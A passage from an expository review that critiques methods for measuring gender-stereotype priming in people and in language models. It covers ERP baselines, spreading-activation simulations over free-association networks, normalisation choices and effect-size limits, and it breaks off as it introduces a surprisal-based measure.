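|---|---|---|---|
| N400 (200–350 ms) | Man | 1.91 | 1.40 |
| N400 (200–350 ms) | Woman | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| P300 (300–550 ms) | Man | 4.81 | 4.45 |
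| P300 (300–550 ms) | Woman | 4.77 | 4.07 |

The voltage is lower after female-typed words in every row. For the man's face, these words are the inconsistent primes, so the lower voltage looks like a larger N400. For the woman's face, the inconsistent primes are the male-typed words, and the higher voltage after them looks like a larger P300. A single difference between the two word lists could therefore explain much of what seem to be two separate reactions. The crossed priming effect is only about 0.1 µV in the N400 window and 0.2 µV in the P300 window, though it reaches about 0.4 µV for the P300 at the back of the head.

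Such a difference could arise from the baseline for the ERPs. The researchers measured voltages relative to the 200 ms before the face appeared, which is 300 to 500 ms after the start of the prime, when the prime would be producing its own N400. If male-typed and female-typed words differ in that N400, subtracting this baseline would shift the later voltages by different amounts. The 2026 experiment replicated the result, but it used the same words, photographs and timing, so it would have had the same problem.

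Adding a target unrelated to gender, such as a picture of a house with its own response key, would help show whether female-typed words affect responses in general. If they also change the response to the house, the researcher can subtract that change before comparing men with women. Neutral primes would not solve this problem, because a general slowing after female-typed words would still look like interference with *he*. New word lists and a larger set of faces would show whether the asymmetry extends beyond these materials.

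## Simulating priming in a network of word associations

Researchers can calculate activation directly in a simulated network of words, instead of inferring it from key presses or voltages. Abramski and colleagues did this for people and three language models, using the 500 pairs of gendered primes and stereotyped adjectives.

### Collecting the associations

The human data come from the Small World of Words, a free association study that Simon De Deyne and colleagues published in 2019. Participants, mostly native English speakers, saw a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind. The version Abramski and colleagues used has 100 sets of three responses for each of 12,282 cues.

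They then collected the same kind of data from language models and called it the LLM World of Words. They prompted the models to write the first three words they associated with an input word, separated by commas, with no other text. They asked for answers as short as possible and gave one example, the input *sea* with the output *water, beach, sun*. They ran the prompt 100 times for every cue. In the journal version, Abramski and colleagues specify that the models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three are small models, and their makers have since released newer ones.

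As with ratings, 100 runs of one model cannot replace 100 people, because the runs differ only in that the model picks its words partly at random. The human data contain 116,640 different responses and Haiku's only 15,275. If *gentle* appears 20 times in response to a cue, about a fifth of the participants made that link in the human data, whereas in a model's data a single model gives *gentle* about one time in five.

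Abramski and colleagues then corrected spellings and made plural nouns singular, so that *men* became *man*. This merged some cues and left 11,545. Where a merged cue had more than 100 sets of responses, they kept 100 at random.

### From responses to links

Each word becomes a node, and a link joins each cue to each of its responses. The link's weight is the number of times the response occurred, so if *cat* occurs 20 times in response to *dog*, the link from *dog* to *cat* has a weight of 20. Abramski and colleagues then removed the direction of the links. Where two words were linked both ways, they kept the larger weight, so links with weights of 20 and 25 became a single link with a weight of 25.

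Ignoring the direction of links makes the simulation easier to run. More than half of the words in the human network were responses but never cues, so with directed links, activation could enter those nodes but never leave. However, ignoring direction also makes one-way associations work both ways. For example, many people might answer *man* to the cue *macho* while hardly anyone answers *macho* to *man*. The undirected link would still carry activation from *man* to *macho*, which is the direction that matters when *man* is the prime.

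Abramski and colleagues then removed words that are not in WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary. They also removed links with a weight of 1, because a response that occurs only once may be a fluke. Finally, they kept only the largest connected part of the network, so that activation from any node can reach every other node.

| Source | Links before filtering | Links after filtering | Nodes after filtering | Average links per node |
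|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,164,026 | 317,344 | 24,308 | 26.1 |
| Mistral | 417,697 | 199,103 | 20,339 | 19.6 |
| Llama3 | 770,458 | 546,866 | 38,987 | 28.1 |
| Haiku | 77,698 | 64,599 | 15,596 | 8.3 |

The filters removed 73% of the human links but only 17% of Haiku's, presumably because people give more unusual answers. Some of the lost links may be relevant to a gender test. Suppose one person in 100 answers *gentle* to *woman*, and one in 100 answers *woman* to *gentle*. The larger count is 1, so the filters remove the link, even though two people made the connection independently. Few people are likely to give a stereotyped trait among their first three responses to *woman*, so weak links like this one may account for much of the stereotype.

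WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but not pronouns, so a network built this way cannot include pairs such as *nurse–she*, which researchers have often used in studies with people.

The WordNet filter also lets some nonsense through. Mistral gave the responses *input*, *output* and *association* much more often than people did, apparently because it was repeating words from its instructions. All three are ordinary English words, so the filter keeps them. Abramski and colleagues point out that *input* is a sensible response to *feedback* but not to *monkey*, which makes it hard to remove the bad cases automatically. A node like this probably carries activation between unrelated words. A researcher could delete these few nodes and check whether the score changes.

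### How activation spreads

Abramski and colleagues simulated priming with spreadr, a free R package. *spreadr* (Siew, 2019) describes the method, which comes from earlier simulations of how people recognise spoken words. The method treats activation as a fixed quantity that moves around the network. At each step, every node keeps a set proportion of its activation and divides the rest among its neighbours. In a weighted network, a neighbour with a heavier link gets a larger share.

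Let $A_k(j)$ be the activation of node *j* after *k* steps, $w_{ij}$ the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, and $s_i$ the total weight of all the links at node *i*. If each node keeps a proportion *q*, then:

$$A_{k+1}(j) = q\,A_k(j) + (1-q)\sum_i A_k(i)\,\frac{w_{ij}}{s_i}$$

The first term is what node *j* keeps, and the second is what it receives from its neighbours.

The user chooses three settings. Abramski and colleagues gave the prime a starting activation equal to the number of nodes in the network (24,308 for the human network). Each node kept half of its activation at each step. They ran the simulation for a number of steps equal to twice the network's diameter, which is the number of links on the shortest path between the two words furthest apart.

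They left the other settings at their defaults. According to the current manual, *Simulating Spreading Activation in a Network* (Siew, 2026), activation does not decay by default, so the total stays the same throughout. Abramski and colleagues describe activation as decaying over time, as in the theory of Collins and Loftus, but with these settings it only spreads out more thinly.

The starting activation does not affect the final score, because doubling it would double every activation level in the network and the later rescaling would cancel that out. The number of steps matters much more, as a small example shows.

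### A network of four words

Suppose that a network contains only *woman*, *man*, *gentle* and *strong*, with these invented link weights:

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| *woman–man* | 10 |
| *woman–gentle* | 6 |
| *woman–strong* | 2 |
| *man–gentle* | 2 |
| *man–strong* | 6 |

The prime is *woman*, with a starting activation of 100. In the first step, it keeps 50 and passes on 50. Its links have a total weight of 18, so *gentle* receives 50 × 6/18 = 16.7, *strong* receives 50 × 2/18 = 5.6 and *man* receives 50 × 10/18 = 27.8.

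In the second step, all four words pass on half of their activation. *Gentle* keeps 8.3 and receives 8.3 from *woman* and 1.5 from *man*, for a total of 18.2 when calculated from unrounded values. *Strong* keeps 2.8 and receives 2.8 from *woman* and 4.6 from *man*, for a total of 10.2. The first step reflected only the direct links, while the second also includes the route from *woman* through *man* to *strong*.

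| Steps | *gentle* | *strong* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 14.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 0.1 |
| Very many | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0.0 |

*Gentle* and *strong* both end up at 15.4, which is each word's percentage share of the total link weight. The links at each of these two words have a total weight of 8, and those at *woman* and *man* total 18 each. The sum over the four words is 52, and 8/52 is 15.4%. At this point, the same amount of activation flows in both directions along each link, so the words' activations stop changing.

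Starting from *man* leads to the same final levels. After enough steps, a target's activation level depends on how well connected the target is, not on which prime was used. Some researchers run long simulations to measure this connectedness. *How to predict creativity ratings from written narratives* (2026) treats the long-run level as a measure of how central a word is in the network. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) describes simulations of 5,000 steps, also with half the activation retained, and notes that the results reflect features such as the number of links and the size of the network.

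This is a reason to stop a priming test early. The four-word network has a diameter of 2, because *gentle* and *strong* are two links apart. Running it for twice the diameter takes four steps, and by then the difference between the targets has fallen from 11.1 to 2.8. Activation may fade faster or more slowly in a network of 24,308 words, and Abramski and colleagues do not report the diameters of their networks. Under their rule, networks with different diameters also run for different numbers of steps.

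Siew calls the choice of settings "somewhat arbitrary" and argues that the important thing is for the general result to hold across a range of values. Siew simulated semantic priming with four levels of retention, from .2 to .8, and got similar results each time. Abramski and colleagues report only one combination of settings. It would be easy to calculate the gender score after every step, and a score that appeared only at certain steps would deserve little trust.

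These numbers are also probabilities in a random walk. A walker starts at *woman* and at each step is equally likely to stay put or follow a link, choosing heavier links more often. After two steps, the walker has an 18.2% chance of being at *gentle*. The simulation calculates these probabilities directly, without simulating thousands of separate walks. A step does not correspond to any number of milliseconds, so the simulation has no equivalent of a 300 ms SOA.

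### Adjusting for well-connected words

A common word such as *kind* probably has many links and receives a lot of activation from almost any prime. A few such words could dominate a score based on the raw activation levels. Abramski and colleagues therefore rescale the levels, a step they call normalisation. They put the levels into a table with one column for each prime and one row for each word in the network. They divide each number by the size of its column, then divide each result by the size of its row.

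The L1 norm and the L2 norm are two common measures of the size of a column or row. The L1 norm is the sum of its numbers, ignoring minus signs, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the numbers 3 and 4, the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5. Abramski and colleagues used the L2 norm for gender.

After two steps in the four-word network, the activation of *gentle* is 18.2 when the prime is *woman* and 10.2 when it is *man*. The two columns are equal in size, so dividing by column size does not affect the comparison. The L2 norm of the row is √(18.2² + 10.2²) = 20.9, so the normalised activations are .87 and .49, a difference of .38.

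Suppose the researcher adds a third prime, *mother*, which gives *gentle* an activation of 30 and whose column is the same size as the others. The L2 norm of the row rises to 36.5. The normalised levels for *woman* and *man* fall to .50 and .28, and the difference between them shrinks from .38 to .22, even though the links in the network and the raw activations from *woman* and *man* are unchanged. The score for one pair of primes therefore depends on which other primes are in the table.

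Normalising a row divides both levels by the same number, so it changes the size of a difference but not its sign. The size affects how much each target counts in the final score. This complicates the check of leaving out one pair of primes at a time, because removing *mother* and *father* and then normalising again also changes the differences for the other four pairs. It is clearer to do the check both with and without normalising again.

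Using the logarithm of the ratio between the two levels would avoid the problem. For *gentle*, this is ln(18.2/10.2) = .58, and it stays at .58 however many primes the researcher adds. A ratio also removes the general effect of a well-connected target, which is what normalising the rows was meant to do. Targets that receive almost no activation would need some care, because tiny levels can produce huge ratios.

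### When the norm changes the answer

The choice between the L1 and L2 norms made a large difference in another part of the 2025 paper. Abramski and colleagues used *democrat* and *republican* as primes and measured the activation of words that people associate with eight emotions, nearly 1,000 for each. With the L2 norm, the human network showed stronger links to *republican* for all eight emotions, including joy and sadness. With the L1 norm, joy was more strongly linked to *democrat* and sadness to *republican*.

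They chose L1 because its results were closer to what they expected from Robert Plutchik's theory of emotions, in which joy and sadness are opposites. They disclose this and list the choice of norm as a limitation. But a result can't count as evidence for an expectation if the method was chosen because it gave that result. The argument for L1 is also weaker than it seems, because even with L1, Mistral's network linked all eight emotions more strongly to *republican*, although some of the differences were not statistically significant.

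A better reason to prefer L1 here seems to be that it scales all primes equally, because activation does not decay and every column therefore has the same sum. The L2 norm is larger when a few words hold most of the activation. Suppose two primes each spread 100 units, and an emotion word receives 1 unit from each. The first prime leaves 40 units on one word and 1 unit on each of 60 others. The second leaves 20 on one word and 1 on each of 80 others.

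| | First prime | Second prime |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the column | 100 | 100 |
| Emotion word divided by L1 norm | .010 | .010 |
| L2 norm of the column | 40.7 | 21.9 |
| Emotion word divided by L2 norm | .025 | .046 |

With L2, the word seems almost twice as strongly linked to the second prime, and the same would be true of every other word that received 1 unit from each prime. This could explain why all eight emotions leaned towards the same party, but Abramski and colleagues do not say whether the activation from *democrat* was more concentrated.

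In a gender test, the same distortion would raise the score for one set of adjectives and lower it for the other. If activation from the male primes were more concentrated, all the adjectives would seem more strongly linked to women. Abramski and colleagues say that L1 and L2 gave similar patterns for gender, which is reassuring, but publishing both sets of scores would still be useful.

### From activation levels to a score

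For each target, Abramski and colleagues subtract the normalised level after the stereotype-inconsistent prime from the level after its consistent partner. Let $p_F$ and $p_M$ be a matched pair of female and male primes, such as *woman* and *man*, and let $AL_p(t)$ be the normalised activation level of target *t* after prime *p*. For the female-typed and male-typed targets respectively:

$$\text{Diff}_F(t) = AL_{p_F}(t) - AL_{p_M}(t)$$

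$$\text{Diff}_M(t) = AL_{p_M}(t) - AL_{p_F}(t)$$

Each set has 125 differences, and a positive difference fits the stereotype in both sets. The 2024 version subtracted the result for the male prime from the result for the female prime in both sets, so a stereotype about men appeared as a negative number.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test summarises each set of differences. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. Suppose there are only five differences: .30, .22, −.15, .12 and −.05. The smallest, −.05, has rank 1, and the largest, .30, has rank 5. The positive differences have ranks 5, 4 and 2, which add up to 11, and the negative ones have ranks 3 and 1, which add up to 4.

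If positive and negative differences were equally likely at every size, the positive ranks would add up to 7.5 on average. The test compares the actual sum, $W_+$, with the sum expected by chance:

$$Z = \frac{W_+ - n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}} \qquad\qquad r = \frac{Z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of differences and *r* is the effect size. In the example, *Z* is 3.5/3.71 = .94 and *r* is .94/√5 = .42. Abramski and colleagues do not give a formula for their effect size, but this is the usual one, and their numbers fit it closely.

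Readers may assume that *r* can reach 1, like a correlation, but it can't in samples of this size. It is highest when every difference is positive, so that $W_+$ includes all the ranks and equals $n(n+1)/2$. Putting this into the formula gives:

$$r_{\max} = \frac{n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n(n+1)(2n+1)/24}} = \sqrt{\frac{3(n+1)}{2(2n+1)}}$$

The maximum effect size is .870 for 50 differences and .868 for 125, and it approaches .866 for very large samples. An effect size of .43 with 125 differences is therefore about half of the maximum, which means that the positive differences account for about 75% of the sum of all ranks.

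The score *r* measures how consistently the differences point in one direction, with more weight on the larger ones. Once every difference is positive, making them all ten times larger has no effect on *r*, so a network with tiny but consistent differences can have the same score as one with much larger differences.

### Does simulated activation match human response times?

To validate the method, Abramski and colleagues used lexical decision times from the Semantic Priming Project. They took 50 of the project's 1,661 targets, each with a related prime and an unrelated one. For example, people had responded to *coral* after *reef* and after *snob*. Abramski and colleagues activated all 100 primes in each network and compared each target's activation after its two primes. They also tested whether people had responded faster when the target's activation was higher.

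| Network | Effect size (*r*) | Correlation between activation and response time |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | .870 | −.626 |
| Mistral | .859 | −.615 |
| Llama3 | .869 | −.614 |
| Haiku | .866 | −.662 |

The human network's effect size of .870 is the maximum for 50 targets, so the related prime produced more activation for every target. In the other three networks, the effect size can be used to work out how many targets got more activation from the unrelated prime, because these targets have the negative ranks. Llama3's effect size of .869 means that the negative ranks add up to about 1, so there was one such target, with the smallest difference of all. The negative ranks add up to about 3 in Haiku, which means one or two such targets, and to about 8 in Mistral, which means between one and three.

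Abramski and colleagues note that these effect sizes are comparable to the one for human response times, which is .87 without its minus sign. They are comparable only because both have reached the maximum. People responded faster after the related prime for all 50 targets, and the networks' results nearly always went in the same direction. The similar effect sizes do not show that activation and response times changed by similar amounts.

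Most of the correlation between simulated activation levels and response times could come from the simple difference between related and unrelated primes, although the correlations seem to be stronger evidence because they use the size of each response time. The 2024 version of the article lists all 100 response times. A variable that is 1 for related primes and 0 for unrelated ones has a correlation of about −.75 with those times (using ranks, as Abramski and colleagues did). The correlation for the simulated activation levels is slightly weaker.

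This comparison is a slightly unfair test of the networks. People recognise some words slowly whatever comes before them, and normalisation deliberately removes most differences between targets. For example, people responded more slowly to *britain* after *england* than to *write* after *oxygen*, which no measure of association could predict. A fairer test would check whether the targets with the largest difference in activation also had the largest priming effects. The published correlations do not show this.

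### How the 50 targets were probably chosen

Abramski and colleagues say only that they used a subset of the data, but their list suggests that they picked targets with large priming effects. Apart from tiny departures due to rounding, the list is ordered from the largest effect to the smallest. Responses to *britain* were 1.46 standard deviations faster after the related prime, and responses to *stiff*, the last word, were .68 standard deviations faster. A random sample of 50 targets would almost certainly have included some with little or no priming, because the average response time for a single pair is noisy.

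Siew had already done a similar test with 100 randomly selected targets from the same project. Siew's network, built from an older set of free association norms, had 10,617 words and unweighted links. The correlations between activation and response time were between −.245 and −.273, less than half as strong as those Abramski and colleagues found. The two studies also differ in their networks, number of steps and normalisation, so the choice of targets may not explain the whole difference. But choosing targets with large priming effects separates the response times into a fast group and a slow group, which makes a strong correlation much easier to obtain.

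Siew's result is modest but more convincing. Activation was higher after related primes, even when adjusted for word length, word frequency and several measures of how strongly the two words are associated. Kinney also reports, in *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, that a network built from a language model's output predicts human priming. These networks therefore probably capture something about ordinary word associations.

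Another limitation is that Siew used the response times that the project collected with an SOA of 1,200 ms, which is long enough for participants to form expectations. Abramski and colleagues do not state which SOA they used, so their validation may have the same weakness.

None of the 50 targets tests a gender stereotype. The closest is *prince* after *princess*, but gender is part of what those words mean. Most of the other pairs are obviously related, such as *hula* and *hoop* or *lightning* and *thunder*. Many of them probably have a strong direct link in a free association network, so the target is almost certain to be highly activated. The link between *woman* and *gentle* is likely to be much weaker, and activation may have to travel through several other words. A network could easily do well on these 50 targets and still be inaccurate about gender stereotypes.

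*Scientific Data* published the article in 2025 with the same validation results but without the gender experiment, which Abramski and colleagues moved to the later paper on bias. In the published version, they mention gender bias only as a possible use of the data.

To validate the gender test directly, researchers would need human response times for some of the same 500 pairs, such as *woman–gentle* and *man–gentle*, to check whether pairs with a larger difference in activation also show more priming in people. Lexical decision is the obvious task because the existing validation uses it, but most lexical decision experiments have found little or no stereotype priming in people. If that held for these pairs, a large gender score in the human network would not predict how people respond in the task used to validate the network.

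## What the network test found for people and for language models

Abramski and colleagues gave the gender scores for their four networks in the 2024 version of their article. In the table, a positive score fits the stereotype, and the maximum is .868. The last two columns show how closely the activation levels in each model's network correlate with those in the human network.

| Network | Score, female-typed targets | Score, male-typed targets | Correlation with humans, female-typed | Correlation with humans, male-typed |
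|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | .686 | .695 | – | – |
| Mistral | .323 | .200 | .667 | .655 |
| Llama3 | .153 | .722 | .334 | .648 |
| Haiku | .669 | .412 | .630 | .638 |

All eight scores are positive. In the human network, the differences that fit the stereotype make up about 90% of the sum of ranks for both sets of targets, where 50% would mean no stereotype. In Mistral's network, they make up 69% for female-typed targets and 62% for male-typed ones.

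Llama3's score of .153 is weak evidence of an effect. Abramski and colleagues mark it as significant at p < .05, but with 125 differences it corresponds to a *Z* of about 1.7, which is significant at that level only in a one-sided test. The differences are also not independent.

The correlations don't measure the strength of stereotypes. Mistral has the highest correlation with humans for female-typed targets, but its score is less than half the human score. Activation levels can correlate highly simply because the same primes activate adjectives strongly in both networks, whatever the adjectives' gender. It would be more informative to correlate differences in activation, such as the activation of *gentle* after *woman* minus its activation after *man*.

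Two networks can also have similar scores without containing the same associations. Haiku's score for female-typed targets is almost identical to the human score, but Haiku's network lacks 84% of the human links between words that appear in both networks.

### When the two scores differ

The human scores are almost equal, while Llama3's are far apart. Abramski and colleagues (2025) conclude that Llama3 has stronger stereotypes about men than about women, and that Mistral and Haiku have stronger stereotypes about women. They may be right, but a general difference between the male and female primes would produce the same pattern.

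Let *s* be the part of a difference that is due to the stereotype, and let *g* be the extra activation that male primes give to every adjective, whether male-typed or female-typed. Then:

$$\text{Diff}_F = s - g \qquad\qquad \text{Diff}_M = s + g$$

A large *g* makes the two scores differ even when the stereotypes are equally strong, and if *g* is larger than *s*, the female-typed difference becomes negative. The average of the two scores is safer to interpret than the gap between them because *g* cancels out of the average.

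The published scores are based on ranks, so this arithmetic applies to them only loosely. Their midpoints are .69 for humans, .54 for Haiku, .44 for Llama3 and .26 for Mistral. This order matches the paper's conclusion that the human network has the strongest gender stereotypes overall and Mistral's the weakest. But Abramski and colleagues do not test whether the networks differ reliably, and the midpoints for Haiku and Llama3 are fairly close.

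Researchers could estimate *g* with adjectives unrelated to gender, such as *round* or *early*. This would need no new data, because the simulation already calculates an activation level for every word in the network. If the male primes in Llama3's network also activate *round* more than the female primes do, at least part of the gap does not reflect a stereotype.

### Which primes produce the effect

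Abramski and colleagues' 2024 article reports that *mother* and *masculine* seem to activate targets more than other primes do "across the board", and suggests that these two words may therefore carry more bias. But a prime that activates every adjective strongly adds to *g*, not to *s*. If *masculine* activates both *gentle* and *forceful* more than *feminine* does, it raises the male-typed score and lowers the female-typed one, while *mother* has the opposite effect.

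*Masculine* probably stands out because it describes a quality and makes people think of other words for qualities, whereas people who see the cue *father* are likely to think of family members. For example, the adjective *forceful* had much higher activation after *masculine* than after *feminine* in all four networks.

To see how large a score one such pair could produce, suppose that the 25 differences for *feminine/masculine* all fit the stereotype and are also the 25 largest, while the other 100 are as likely to go one way as the other. Adding up the ranks as before then gives the score, and the same method works for two or three pairs.

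| Pairs of primes with an effect | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One | .31 |
| Two | .55 |
| Three | .73 |

Both human scores are well above .55, so at least three pairs must contribute to each. This is good evidence that the human result does not depend only on *feminine/masculine*, whose meanings already include stereotyped traits. But a single pair could account for nearly all of Mistral's score of .323 and all of its score of .200. Scores for each pair would show whether one did, but the articles present the separate activation levels only as coloured grids.

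The grids also show that a network with a high overall score can contradict the stereotype for particular words. In Haiku's network, *female* activated *courageous* much more than *male* did, although *courageous* is on the male-typed list. Anthropic's training of Haiku to avoid stereotypes may have overshot for this word. Or Haiku may associate women with pleasant qualities in general, and *courageous* is one of the few clearly pleasant words on the male-typed list. The reversal could also be an accident, because Haiku's words have only about eight links each, so one unusual response can redirect a lot of activation. One reversed word is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

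### Paths from prime to target

Unlike a response time, a network lets researchers see how a prime and a target are connected. In the 2025 paper, Abramski and colleagues trace the paths between the words in four pairs, which they call "mindset streams", in the human and Haiku networks. Two pairs are consistent with gender stereotypes (*feminine–compassionate* and *masculine–forceful*) and two are inconsistent (*feminine–forceful* and *masculine–compassionate*).

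The paths were typically longer for the inconsistent pairs. In Haiku's network, *feminine* leads to *compassionate* through *gentle*, while *masculine* leads there through *gender*, then *woman* or *human*, then *gentle*. In these networks, words for men and women are generally closely associated, so some of the activation from a male prime reaches female-typed traits through words for women. This makes the priming effect smaller than the direct links alone would suggest.

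Paths also help researchers find mistakes. If a path from *man* to *kind* went through *type*, they would know that the network had used the wrong sense of *kind*.

However, these paths add little evidence of a stereotype beyond the scores. They cover four of the 500 pairs, and all four use *feminine* or *masculine*, the primes most likely to have short paths to stereotyped traits. Counting links also ignores their weights, so an association that two people gave counts as much as one that 50 people gave. Spreading activation also follows every available route, not just the shortest. Calculating the shortest path for all 500 pairs and comparing the 250 matched differences in length would be easy, and the result would at least not depend on which examples were chosen.

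In the human network, the words on the paths between *feminine* and *forceful* were more often unpleasant than pleasant, while those between *masculine* and *compassionate* were more often pleasant. Abramski and colleagues suggest that people may judge a woman who defies the stereotype more harshly than a man who does. But *forceful* is a less pleasant word than *compassionate*, so the words around it are likely to be less pleasant too, whichever prime the path starts from. The fair comparison is between *feminine–forceful* and *masculine–forceful*.

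The paper is also inconsistent about Haiku. The results section reports the same pattern of unpleasant words in Haiku's network, but the discussion presents that pattern as a difference between humans and Haiku.

The human paths for inconsistent pairs also included many words related to sex, while Haiku's included none. This could reflect how Anthropic trained the model to respond, but the human network also has far more words and links for a path to pass through.

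### Associations, definitions and categories

Abramski and colleagues (2026) asked whether stereotypes are weaker in networks built from more deliberate kinds of knowledge than free associations. They start from the theory that people have a fast, associative way of thinking (System 1) and a slower, more logical one (System 2). They use free associations to represent System 1, and definitions and categories to represent System 2.

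In the definition network, each word is linked to the words in its definition. If *doctor* is defined as "a person licensed to practise medicine", it is linked to *person*, *licensed*, *practise* and *medicine*. In the category network, each word is linked to its synonyms, its opposites, broader categories and narrower ones, so *doctor* is linked to *physician* and *neurologist*. Abramski and colleagues built all three networks for humans, Mistral and Llama3, but not for Haiku. They then ran the usual simulation with the ten primes and the longer list of 172 targets.

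In the human networks, the stereotype effect was strongest for associations and much weaker for definitions and categories. This held for traits, home and career, art and science, and professions. Mistral and Llama3 showed no such pattern. Their scores varied from topic to topic, and Mistral's scores for female-typed targets changed little from one kind of network to another. The study presents these scores only in graphs, so the sizes of the differences are hard to compare with the earlier results.

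The agreement across topics strengthens the case that the human association network contains gender stereotypes, because the pleasantness of the words is unlikely to explain all four results.

The category network was the one exception in the human results. Its score was negative for female-typed targets and slightly positive for male-typed ones, so male primes tended to activate *nurse* and *laundry* as well as *doctor* and *business*. Abramski and colleagues suggest that this comes from the use of *man* for people in general. In the earlier formula, *g* was larger than *s*. The L2 normalisation could also contribute, if activation from the male primes spreads more evenly through the category network.

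Llama3's definition network had a stranger pattern, and the study's explanation of it contradicts the reported results. The first two columns below give those results, and the third gives what they imply.

| Targets | Fits the stereotype? | Primes that activate them more |
|---|---|---|
| Female-typed professions, such as *nurse* | Yes | Female |
| Male-typed professions, such as *plumber* | No | Female |
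| Female-typed traits, such as *gentle* | No | Male |
| Male-typed traits, such as *dominant* | Yes | Male |

In these results, professions are more strongly associated with women and traits with men, but Abramski and colleagues write that all professions are more strongly associated with men and all traits with women. Either the reported directions or the interpretation must be wrong.

They also describe stereotypes in the models as "random and unstable", but a whole topic leaning towards one gender is not random, because the formula predicts it when *g* varies by topic and is larger than *s*. Some of the variation between topics may still be chance. The professions have 18 targets of each type and therefore 90 differences. Even if those were independent, chance alone would produce a score at least .1 from zero about a third of the time.

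### Is this a difference between human and machine memory?

Abramski and colleagues conclude that people's structured knowledge helps to regulate bias and that the models lack this mechanism. The main difficulty is that they took the "human" definitions and categories from WordNet, a reference work that lexicographers wrote and edited, while the models produced their own in response to prompts. So the human results compare ordinary people's associations with experts' work, while the model results compare two kinds of answer from the same model.

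A lexicographer has no reason to mention women in a definition of *laundry*, so the weaker effect in WordNet shows that a good dictionary leaves out stereotypes, not that people do so when they think carefully. The WordNet networks also have no connection to the people who supplied the associations. If a researcher compared the same networks with Mistral's associations and found a weaker stereotype effect in WordNet, Mistral would seem to have the "human" pattern.

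The models' categories were also often just associations. When Abramski and colleagues asked for opposites, the models tended to supply one even for words that have none, such as *table* for *chair*. WordNet leaves such entries empty. In a separate analysis, they found that each model's association and category networks could be merged with little loss of information, while the three human networks could not. They see this as a sign that the models lack some human knowledge of categories. That is possible, but ordinary people might also answer *table* if asked for the opposite of *chair*.

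The networks differ in other ways too. Only the association links have weights, and the average number of links per word varies widely.

| Source | Associations | Definitions | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and WordNet | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| Mistral | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama3 | 28 | 23 | 8 |

The human stereotype effect weakened as the networks became sparser, while Mistral's networks stayed about equally dense. Sparseness may therefore explain some of the human pattern. To check, one could remove the weights from the human association network, delete links at random until each word has about six left, and recalculate the scores.

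Some targets suit one kind of network better than another. *Parent* is on the female-typed list, so the scoring counts a link between *father* and *parent* as evidence against a stereotype. But a father is a parent by definition, and this link stood out in the definition networks of both models.

The fairest test would ask ordinary people to define the same words and name their categories, using the instructions the models received. If the stereotype effect were still weaker in their definitions than in their associations, the conclusion about human memory would be much more convincing.

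### Newer models and other languages

All of these results come from small, early models, and the 2026 study used only Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable and were trained differently, so these scores are a poor guide to how they would do. Abramski and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper that their earlier research found less negative associations with science and mathematics in newer GPT models than in older ones. Gender associations may have changed too, but nobody seems to have published results from this network test for a model released in 2026.

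Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, reanalysed the same human and model associations with a different measure. They asked whether abstract cues, such as *belief*, lead to more masculine responses than concrete cues, such as *chair*. They scored how masculine each response was using 12 other language models, which represent words as lists of numbers, by measuring whether the response was closer to words like *man* or to words like *woman*.

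| Source of associations | Average correlation between concreteness and masculinity |
|---|---|
| Humans | −.18 |
| Mistral | −.14 |
| Llama3 | −.22 |
| Haiku | −.18 |

The negative correlations mean that more abstract cues had more masculine responses. This test is a useful comparison, although it is not a prime-target test because its cues need not relate to gender. The human associations were the most gendered in the network test but not here, and the four averages here are close together. The ranking of people and models therefore depends on which kind of gender association a researcher measures.

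The result also suggests a possible confound in the list of 172 targets. Many female-typed words are concrete, such as *laundry*, *kitchen* and *pottery*, while male-typed words include abstract ones such as *success*, *logic* and *economics*. If abstract words are generally associated with men, some of the effect in these topics may reflect abstractness rather than stereotypes about homes, careers or science. The correlations are small, so this probably explains only part of the effect, but future lists should match the two sets for concreteness.

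No version of the network test seems to have been published in another language either. Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan found the link between abstract words and men in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin Chinese and Persian, but they used word vectors, not association networks. For German, *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) could supply the human associations. A model network with as many cues as the English one and 100 runs per cue would need about 1.2 million short responses. Traits would be a better starting point than professions, because most German nouns for professions have separate masculine and feminine forms.

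## Measuring priming from a language model's own probabilities

The network method needs more than a million responses from each model, and its scores depend on how the researcher filters the links and how long activation spreads. A more direct method is to put the prime in the model's input and look up the probability that each target comes next. For example, a model given "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." assigns probabilities to *She*, *He* and every other continuation.

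Running a language model on the same text again gives the same probabilities, so repeating a sentence adds no information. The sample consists of the different primes and sentence wordings, and a researcher can enlarge it only by adding more of them.

### Surprisal and the log-odds shift

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word *w* is in a context *c*:

$$S(w \mid c) = -\log_2 P(w \mid c)$$

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds a bit. Surprisal is useful here because it is related to how people process words. In *Strong Prediction*, surprisal from OpenAI's GPT-3 predicted the size of people's N400 better than measures of how similar each word was to its context did. Higher surprisal goes with a larger N400, so the priming effect is the surprisal for inconsistent pairs minus the surprisal for consistent pairs, as with response times.

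When two targets compete, as *she* and *he* do, the log-odds shift combines them in one number:

$$\text{shift} = \ln\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{prime})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{prime})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{control})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{control})}$$

The control is a similar sentence without the prime. The probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | *she* | *he* | Odds of *she* to *he* | Log-odds |
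|---|---|---|---|---|
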